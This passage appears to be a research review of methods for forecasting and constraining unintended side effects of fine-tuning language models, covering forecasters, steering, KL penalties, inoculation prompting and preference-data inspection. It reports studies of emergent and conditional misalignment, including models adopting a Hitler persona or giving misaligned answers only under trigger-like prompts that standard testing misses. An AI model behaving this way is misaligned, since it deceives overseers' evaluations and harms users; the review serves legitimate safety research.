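To see which failures emerged, the researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, both before and after fine-tuning. Each question had one misaligned option. They counted a failure only if the increase in misaligned answers was statistically significant and larger than the usual change from fine-tuning that model on harmless questions and answers. Comparing against harmless fine-tuning removes much of the general drift that complicates the first DSSE collection.

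Their forecaster combines four numbers:

- $r$ is how often the failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- $m$ is how often the original model already chooses the misaligned answers.
- $c$ is a score for how coherently the data pushes a model towards this failure. GPT-5 samples the dataset and writes a short report on any harmful patterns, and Gemini 2.5 Pro turns the report into a score.
- $c_{\max}$ is the dataset's highest such score for any of the 16 failures.

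A logistic regression, fitted to results from the 12 weaker models, converts these into a probability $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.97 + 0.96\,r + 2.40\,c_{\max} - 0.50\,c - 0.19\,m.$$

Each input is measured in standard deviations from its average. The forecast is 12% when all four inputs are average, and 48% when the two data scores are each one standard deviation higher. These two scores have a correlation of 0.97, and dropping $c$ from the formula made the forecasts no worse, so the negative weight on $c$ doesn't mean that data aimed at a failure is safer.

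Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on 426 questions about the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which they had used to fit it. Its AUC was 0.801, meaning that about 80% of the time it gave a higher probability to a failure that emerged than to one that didn't. Its yes-or-no accuracy was 69.7% on a balanced set of questions. Its Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, was 0.134. Since 22% of the failures emerged, forecasting 22% every time would score about 0.173.

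The 17 language models that the researchers tested did much worse when they only read a sample of the data and gave a probability, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. When its prompt included all four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the outcomes almost as well as the forecaster, with an AUC of 0.785. But its Brier score was 0.206, worse than forecasting 22% every time.

The forecaster is less specific than its overall AUC suggests. The next table breaks the AUC down for versions fitted on slightly less data.

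| Information used | All questions | Comparing outcomes for the same failure | Comparing outcomes for the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the failure emerged before | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| That, plus the original model's rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| All four numbers | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

Reading the training data helped the forecaster predict which datasets would cause a given failure. But the general record of which failures tend to emerge worked just as well for predicting what failures a particular dataset would cause. A developer could use the forecaster to pick out a risky dataset, but it would probably be little help in predicting how that dataset's side effects will differ from those of other risky data.

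The forecaster also had an easier reading task than the people in the study by Ye and colleagues. Many of the benchmark's datasets contain deliberate examples of a failure, such as flattering answers to bad business plans, which a careful reader can spot. DSSE-1.1 would be a good test of how well the forecaster performs when the flaw is harder to see. The benchmark also covers only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in conversation.

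The forecasts don't yet reliably identify which examples cause the problem. Chen and colleagues used them to choose 244 of 1,000 ordinary conversations to remove from a dataset. Compared with removing 244 at random, this led to less misalignment in two models and more in GPT-4.1, while the fourth model showed almost none either way. In conversations of up to 30 turns with GPT-4.1, the targeted removal had no clear advantage over leaving the data alone.

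### Adding a summary of the data to the original model

A different approach is to make the original model behave as if it had already trained on the data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, do this in three steps. They first run the training examples through the original model and record the activations at each example's last token. They then average these at every layer:

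$$\bar h^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}.$$

Finally, they ask the original model test questions while adding a multiple $k$ of this average to its activations,

$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + k\,\bar h^{(l)},$$

and measure how often the behaviour appears. No weights change. On one dataset, the procedure took 449 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3-14B, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. For Gemma 3 12B it took 708 seconds instead of 7,371.

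The main tests used datasets that carry a hidden preference, as in the owl experiments. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in these datasets. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite in the hidden preference | Original model | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
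| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The prediction for Reagan has the right direction but is far too small. The method also underestimated the shift for pandas in the larger Qwen2.5-32B, predicting a rate of 23.2% when fine-tuning produced 63.4%. These underestimates matter because a developer might accept a small side effect but not a large one.

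For New York City, the method got even the direction wrong, predicting a rise in the preference when it fell. Fine-tuning on ordinary control data also cut the preference, to 0.8%, so most of the fall probably came from fine-tuning in general. The biased data left the preference slightly higher than the control data did, so the method may have correctly detected the biased data's upward effect but missed a much larger effect of training.

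The prediction also depends heavily on $k$. In a test on harmless instructions, the original model gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time, and fine-tuning raised this to 44.85%. The predicted rate was 46.9% with $k=1$ and 52.1% with $k=2$, but 1.1% with $k=3$, because adding too much of the average makes the model produce nonsense. Wang and colleagues report the "best result" from a range of values that starts at zero. In their safety tests on instruction data, this was the highest predicted rate, not the one closest to the actual rate after fine-tuning. Since $k=0$ gives the original model's rate, choosing the highest rate can never predict a fall. A fairer test would set $k$ using earlier datasets and keep it fixed.

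Four examples were enough to predict the direction of the Reagan shift. But every example in that dataset carried the hidden preference, and Wang and colleagues expect prediction to be harder when biased examples are mixed with ordinary ones.

### Comparing how a model represents different values

Some forecasts don't need the training data. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how teaching a model one value changes its commitment to others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and trained models on 49 of them, one at a time. They used four base models and two training methods, supervised fine-tuning and training on preference pairs.

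They then gave each model scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If the share of decisions that fit a value changes from $a$ to $a'$, the effect of the training on that value is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\[2mm] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a.\end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the remaining gap and gives 0.5, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

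To predict these effects, Liu and colleagues represented each value as a direction inside the original model. They computed one kind of direction, called a persona vector, by having the model write answers that support the value and answers that oppose it, then taking the average difference in activations. (Developers can also use persona vectors to screen training data.) Another method uses gradients to estimate how training on pairs of such answers would shift the activations. If two values have similar directions, teaching one should strengthen the other.

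The best of these methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. Comparing the text of answers that support and oppose each value worked better than that, but not as well as using activations. A developer who reads two rules and judges them unrelated therefore has little reason to trust that judgement.

Even a correlation of 0.45 is modest. If the predictions and effects followed a joint normal distribution, the predictions would put two randomly chosen effects in the right order about 65% of the time. No method based on similarity could reach a correlation of 1, because it would predict the same effect in both directions, and the effects of training differ by direction. Liu and colleagues estimate that such methods could reach at most 0.89. The system-prompt test by Hunter and colleagues made better predictions,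 though for a different set of traits.

Persona vectors may also help developers choose rules that work well together. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted an answer that violated one of the values into a conversation and checked whether the model went back to following its trained values. Models were more likely to do so when the persona vectors for their six values were similar, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions didn't significantly predict this.

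These forecasts start from the value and don't use the dataset that teaches it, so they can't detect an accidental pattern in the examples. They would not have predicted that Tülu 3's training data would make the word "elucidate" a cue for writing code.

### Influence functions and datamodels

Two older methods predict the effect of individual training examples. An influence function estimates how some output $F$ of a trained model would change if training gave one example $z$ slightly more weight:

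$$\frac{dF}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla_\theta F^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the extra weight, $L(z)$ is the loss on the example, and $H$ describes how the total training loss curves around the current weights. The result is large when changing the weights to improve the answer to $z$ would also change $F$. Lu and colleagues use the same kind of overlap between gradients to explain how refusals spread to similar requests.

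A datamodel learns the effects from experiments instead. Researchers train many models on random subsets $S$ of the data, then fit a formula that predicts the output on one fixed test case from which examples the subset contains. The simplest version adds up a separate effect for each example:

$$F(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\theta_i.$$

Liu and colleagues consider their own work closer to datamodels, because both predict the result of training on a whole body of data.

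Influence functions describe small changes, but fine-tuning can change a model a lot, so predictions based on them can fail. In one search, Ye and colleagues trained a generator to write examples that would make answers showing the target behaviour more likely after a single training step. The one-step estimate kept improving as the generator trained, but when they fully fine-tuned models on the generated data, the behaviour peaked early and then declined. For the preference for academia, the score fell from 0.163 to 0.077. This is a harsh test, because training a generator to maximise an estimate favours examples for which the estimate is too high. The result is still a good reason to check one-step predictions against some complete training runs.

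Datamodels avoid the problem by using complete training runs, but this takes a lot of compute. A developer who wants one forecast about one new dataset would usually do better to fine-tune the model on that dataset and test it.

### What each method must know in advance

Each method's accuracy figure comes from a different task, so ranking the methods by accuracy would be unfair. Comparing what a developer needs before using each one is more useful.

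| Method | What it needs | Can it flag a shift nobody has named? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended reading by a language model | The dataset | Yes, but it misses many |
| Alignment Forecasting | The dataset, a list of failures with test questions, and results from earlier fine-tuning | Not yet |
| From Data to Behavior | The dataset, the model's weights, test questions and a value for $k$ | Only if someone notices it in the altered model's answers |
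| Value representations | The model's weights, and contrasting answers for every value | Only among the values on the list |
| Influence functions | The model's gradients and a chosen output | No |
| Datamodels | Many training runs on parts of the data, and a chosen output | No |

Only open-ended reading starts without a list of behaviours. Chen and colleagues suggest that $c_{\max}$ could serve as a general alarm, and propose testing this by hiding some failures while fitting the forecaster. Even if it worked, the alarm would not identify what might go wrong.

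A developer can also fine-tune a small model on the data before training the large one. When Chen and colleagues showed three leading language models what had happened to weaker models trained on the same dataset, their AUCs rose from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76. In a related test, most of the improvement came from the first weaker model. The 72% transfer rate found by Ye and colleagues also supports this approach, but only for side effects that the small model shows. Because their search selected datasets that worked on a small model, it can't measure how often a large model develops a side effect that a small one doesn't. This has happened with GPT-4.1 and insecure code.

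Reading and rehearsal could each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A language model would read the data and list possible side effects, including ones the developer hadn't considered. The developer would then write test questions for each side effect and give them to two small models, one fine-tuned on the rule-teaching data and the other on control data.

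## Can training be constrained so that only the taught rule changes?

Developers can prevent much of a side effect they already know about. Several methods have cut broad misalignment in small models by more than 90%, although some also make the taught behaviour harder to learn. No method yet changes only the taught rule, and suppressing one side effect can cause another.

### Staying close to the original outputs

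A KL penalty discourages a model from changing its output probabilities. Suppose the original model refuses a certain request with probability $p_0$, and a training example teaches it to refuse. If $p$ is the new probability, the penalised loss on that example is

$$-\log p + \lambda\Big[p_0\log\frac{p_0}{p} + (1-p_0)\log\frac{1-p_0}{1-p}\Big].$$

The bracket is the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. The loss is lowest at

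$$p = \frac{1+\lambda p_0}{1+\lambda}.$$

If $p_0$ is 0.04, the trained model refuses 91% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$, 52% with $\lambda = 1$ and 13% with $\lambda = 10$. A stronger penalty on the rule-teaching examples therefore weakens the rule. Soligo and colleagues kept misalignment narrow by penalising changes on other prompts instead. This interferes less with what the training teaches, but it protects only the behaviour those prompts bring out.

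Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this trade-off in four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They used low-rank adaptation to fine-tune each model on 1,000 examples of a small task, such as simplifying text or writing headlines. The table gives averages over five tasks. General ability is the mean score on six benchmarks, and the gain is the increase in how closely answers match the reference answers.

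| Training | General ability lost (points) | Gain on the new task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Penalty of 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Penalty of 0.001, plus as many web passages as examples | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The weakest penalty nearly halved the loss of general ability without reducing performance on the new task. The strongest prevented the loss but also prevented most of the learning. Riemer and colleagues use the divergence in the opposite direction from the example above, which more heavily penalizes answers that the original model assigned very low probability. Their penalty values therefore aren't comparable with those in the example.

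Low-rank adaptation alone was not enough protection. Without a penalty, the 14-billion-weight model finished below the untrained 1.5-billion-weight model on the general benchmarks, even though the number of weights trained was less than 0.5% of the model's total. Low-rank adaptation may still be better than the alternatives. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared it with five other methods that train few weights, and low-rank adaptation caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

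*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compared low-rank adaptation with full fine-tuning for teaching a model new facts. The model learned about 95% of the new facts with either method, but its accuracy on facts it already knew fell from a peak of about 93% to 83% with low-rank adaptation and 78% with full fine-tuning. A penalty on changing the weights preserved 87% of the old facts, but only when it was strong enough to cut learning of the new ones to 44%. According to the paper, this is because such penalties limit the size of the update everywhere, regardless of which old facts overlap with the new ones.

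*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that a KL penalty on text representing the model's earlier training reduced forgetting the most, even when the model generated that text itself. Riemer and colleagues had also tried self-generated text, but it wasn't varied enough to help much. These studies measured abilities, which can stay the same while a model becomes more flattering or refuses more often.

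A KL penalty also penalizes harmful and necessary changes alike. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) introduces an algebra task in which the arithmetic symbols swap meanings. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 30% to 38% of these problems right, but with the penalty it got at most 1%. The original model could not answer questions in Faroese either, yet the penalty did no harm there. The penalty probably interferes most with rules that contradict the model's existing habits, as the swapped symbols do.

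### Steering and removing concepts during training

Persona vectors, the directions that Liu and colleagues used to compare values, can also represent traits such as malice or sycophancy. To extract one, researchers ask the model the same questions under two system prompts, one that calls for the trait and one that calls for good behaviour. A judge model discards answers that don't fit their prompt. For each remaining question $q_i$, the researchers average the activations over the tokens of each answer and take the difference:

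$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\bar h_+(q_i) - \bar h_-(q_i)\big].$$

The vector can then be a tool for screening training data. The developer runs each prompt $x$ and answer $y$ through the original model and measures how far the answer's average activation lies along the vector:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\bar h(x,y)^{\top}e}{\lVert e\rVert}.$$

High-scoring examples are candidates for removal. It makes sense to subtract from each example's score the score of the model's own answer to the same prompt, since some subjects will score high whatever the answer. Removing examples also removes whatever they teach about the rule, and if a trait is spread thinly over the whole dataset, few examples will stand out.

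Persona vectors can also limit a trait during training, through what researchers call preventative steering. The developer adds the unwanted direction to the activations while the model trains,

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha e,$$

and stops adding it afterwards. Suppose the data would push the activations three units towards malice. If steering already supplies those three units, the weights don't need to, and the malice disappears when the steering stops.

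In tests by Kaczér and colleagues, steering the model towards malice during training nearly eliminated broad misalignment from supervised fine-tuning, but it interfered badly with reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%, but with strong steering, accuracy fell to 38%. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers, so the model has less to learn from when steering makes those answers worse.

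Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed in 2025, deletes a direction instead of adding one. For a chosen concept with direction $d$ of length 1, training uses

$$\tilde h = h - d\,d^{\top}h.$$

If a concept's component is deleted from the model's activations during training, later layers never receive it. Changing that component then can't reduce the loss, so the model has to fit the data in some other way. This method fails if the rule depends on the concept, which may be why removing persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B also stopped it from learning the bad advice it was trained on.

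A gentler option is to let the model use a concept but penalise strengthening it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after training on bad financial advice, using a sparse autoencoder. They selected 20 components that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the trained one. Then they retrained the original model with an extra loss. For components that rise with misalignment, it is

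$$\lambda\sum_{k}\max\big(z_k^{\text{tuned}} - z_k^{\text{orig}},\, 0\big)^2,$$

where $z_k$ is the strength of component $k$. A mirrored term covers components that fall.

Penalising the same 20 components also worked for health, legal, career, education and car advice. Across those subjects and finance, the penalty reduced broad misalignment by 93% on average. Success at the taught task fell by a relative 4% or so, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random components didn't have this effect. The method requires a misaligned model, so a developer has to produce the side effect once before preventing it.

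### Naming the unwanted trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting changes only the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When the researchers began each training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions without that instruction in English, but still often used capitals.

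This is probably because the instruction leaves the model less to learn from training. The gradient that raises a token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.99, $1-p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.01, so training pushes the model much less towards Spanish.

The prompt has to describe the trait. When models were trained on insecure code, prompts that mentioned malice or subtle coding errors prevented broad misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt that mentioned only writing code did not. Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a toy test with training answers that were both playful and brief, in which prompting kept almost all of the playfulness and removed almost all of the brevity. But when a prompt drew out more of a trait than the training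 answers contained, training could push the trait below its starting level.

Kaczér and colleagues compared inoculation with other methods while training Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The bad behaviour stands in for a taught rule, so they aimed to keep it on the training subject and prevent it elsewhere. The table shows averages across the four datasets.

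| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the training subject |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Selected ordinary data mixed in | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The penalty and the steering both made the model learn the taught behavior less well. This was a harsh test, because that behavior was itself misaligned, and steering did no harm on the harmless tasks that used supervised fine-tuning. Mixing in ordinary data that misaligned models predicted especially poorly gave the best balance between learning the behavior and limiting changes elsewhere. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their component penalty beat KL penalties, steering and inoculation, but they didn't compare it with mixing in data, so it is unclear which is better.

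Some of these methods work less well when prompts resemble the training data, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment*. One experiment used 90 training answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same formatting instruction as the training examples. Inoculating it by training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most runs. But when the researchers used that prompt again at test time, the rate was close to 100%, and even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" produced the Hitler persona in many answers.

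Mixing in ordinary data can hide misalignment in the same way. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat gave almost no misaligned answers under standard testing, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for them in a code template. Dubiński and colleagues also trained new models on Betley and colleagues' dataset in which users request insecure code for teaching, which had seemed to cause no broad misalignment. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions mentioned preparing a class, but GPT-4o almost never did.

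Riché and Warncke, cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), argue that a fixed training prompt can make any learned behaviour depend on that prompt, including behaviour the developer wants. Developers should therefore test the taught rule without the prompt, and test for the unwanted trait with prompts similar to the training prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the prompt with a small set of added weights, which left substantially fewer unexpected triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests a more selective form of inoculation. The unwanted trait appeared less than with standard inoculation in all 36 comparisons using prompts that didn't ask for it, and the difference was statistically clear in 33.

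### Explaining the rule before demonstrating it

Model spec midtraining adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains the model on generated documents about how it should behave and why. These include internal memos, research reports and blog posts, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*. The fine-tuning demonstrations stay the same, but the added stage is meant to determine in advance which of several lessons the model learns from them, much as diverse edits can rule out more of the shortcuts that fit a dataset.

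*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li and colleagues, introduced the method and tested it on cheese preferences that could reflect several values. Before fine-tuning, one model was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by support for American products. After identical fine-tuning, each model generalised according to the value in its documents. The paper also reports that the method substantially reduced harmful actions by models working as agents.

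These effects may not last through later training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in situations close to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, training on documents about aligned AI and training on documents about misaligned AI gave similar results. The study used different documents, so it doesn't directly contradict the cheese experiment.

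Documents can also introduce side effects, as those about the rubber-duck character did. A real specification could accidentally link two traits if its documents always describe them together.

### Inspecting preference data

These methods all start from a trait or set of prompts that someone has chosen. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, instead search the data for what it might teach. They run a sparse autoencoder on both answers in each preference pair and group the components that tend to be active together. They then look for groups that are more active in the preferred answers, either across many pairs or only for certain kinds of prompt. Another model describes each group in words so a developer can decide whether to allow it.

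They tested this on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B. The predicted changes across the dataset closely matched the actual changes after training ($R^2$ = 0.9), but the match was weaker for patterns tied to particular kinds of prompt ($R^2$ = 0.58). The search found preferred answers that complied with unsafe requests, and training on the data did weaken the model's safeguards. It also found rarer patterns, such as flattering replies to speculative physics.

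To stop the model learning an unwanted concept $u$, the developer can subtract a score for that concept from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda s_u(x,y).$$

Training doesn't push a model toward a concept that earns no reward. Reversing the sign strengthens the concept instead. Bhalla and colleagues used this reversal to strengthen refusals in four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. It was the only method tested that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

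Correction worked less well on rare behaviours. On average, the best available correction reduced each of the four tested, but the drop was statistically clear only for made-up links to sensitive resources. Training still increased questionable fan fiction after examples of it were removed from the preference data, possibly because other examples taught something related.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce five formatting habits one at a time (bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes). Reducing one usually reduced the other four, which suggests that many corrections act on a general concept of style. Corrections that used scores based on autoencoder components were more selective, but they also reduced the chosen habit less.

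### Side effects of the safeguard

These methods generally require a developer to name the unwanted shift in advance. The main exception is the search through preference data, though the developer must still recognise an unwanted concept in the results. KL penalties don't need a named trait either, but they limit wanted changes too. With the other methods, a developer who suppresses sycophancy has no particular protection against a change in refusals, and the safeguard itself might cause one.

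To test this, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination or sycophancy while steering against that trait. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test.

| Model, trained on hallucination data | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strongest steering | Hallucination, strongest steering |
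|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Without steering, all three models scored between 89% and 100% for hallucination, so steering changed refusals far more than the trait it was meant to control. General knowledge and coherence barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change in refusals. Fine-tuning had probably weakened refusals, in which case steering partly restored them. But Tang and colleagues don't report how often the original models complied or how often any model refused harmless requests, so the steered models may have become too cautious.

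Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on the unsafe requests in XSTest. In the larger Qwen model, XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%, and HarmBench compliance did not change. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A suppressed shift can also return with longer training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass through the data, misalignment gradually came back despite a strong penalty on the 20 components. It came back even when they froze every layer after the penalised one, so its return didn't depend on changes to those layers. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's removed the misalignment, so the signal was still passing through that layer in a form the penalty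 didn't cover. They then searched the layer again and found other components that could control misalignment. Adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower when they repeated the longer training, but they could do this only after the misalignment had returned.
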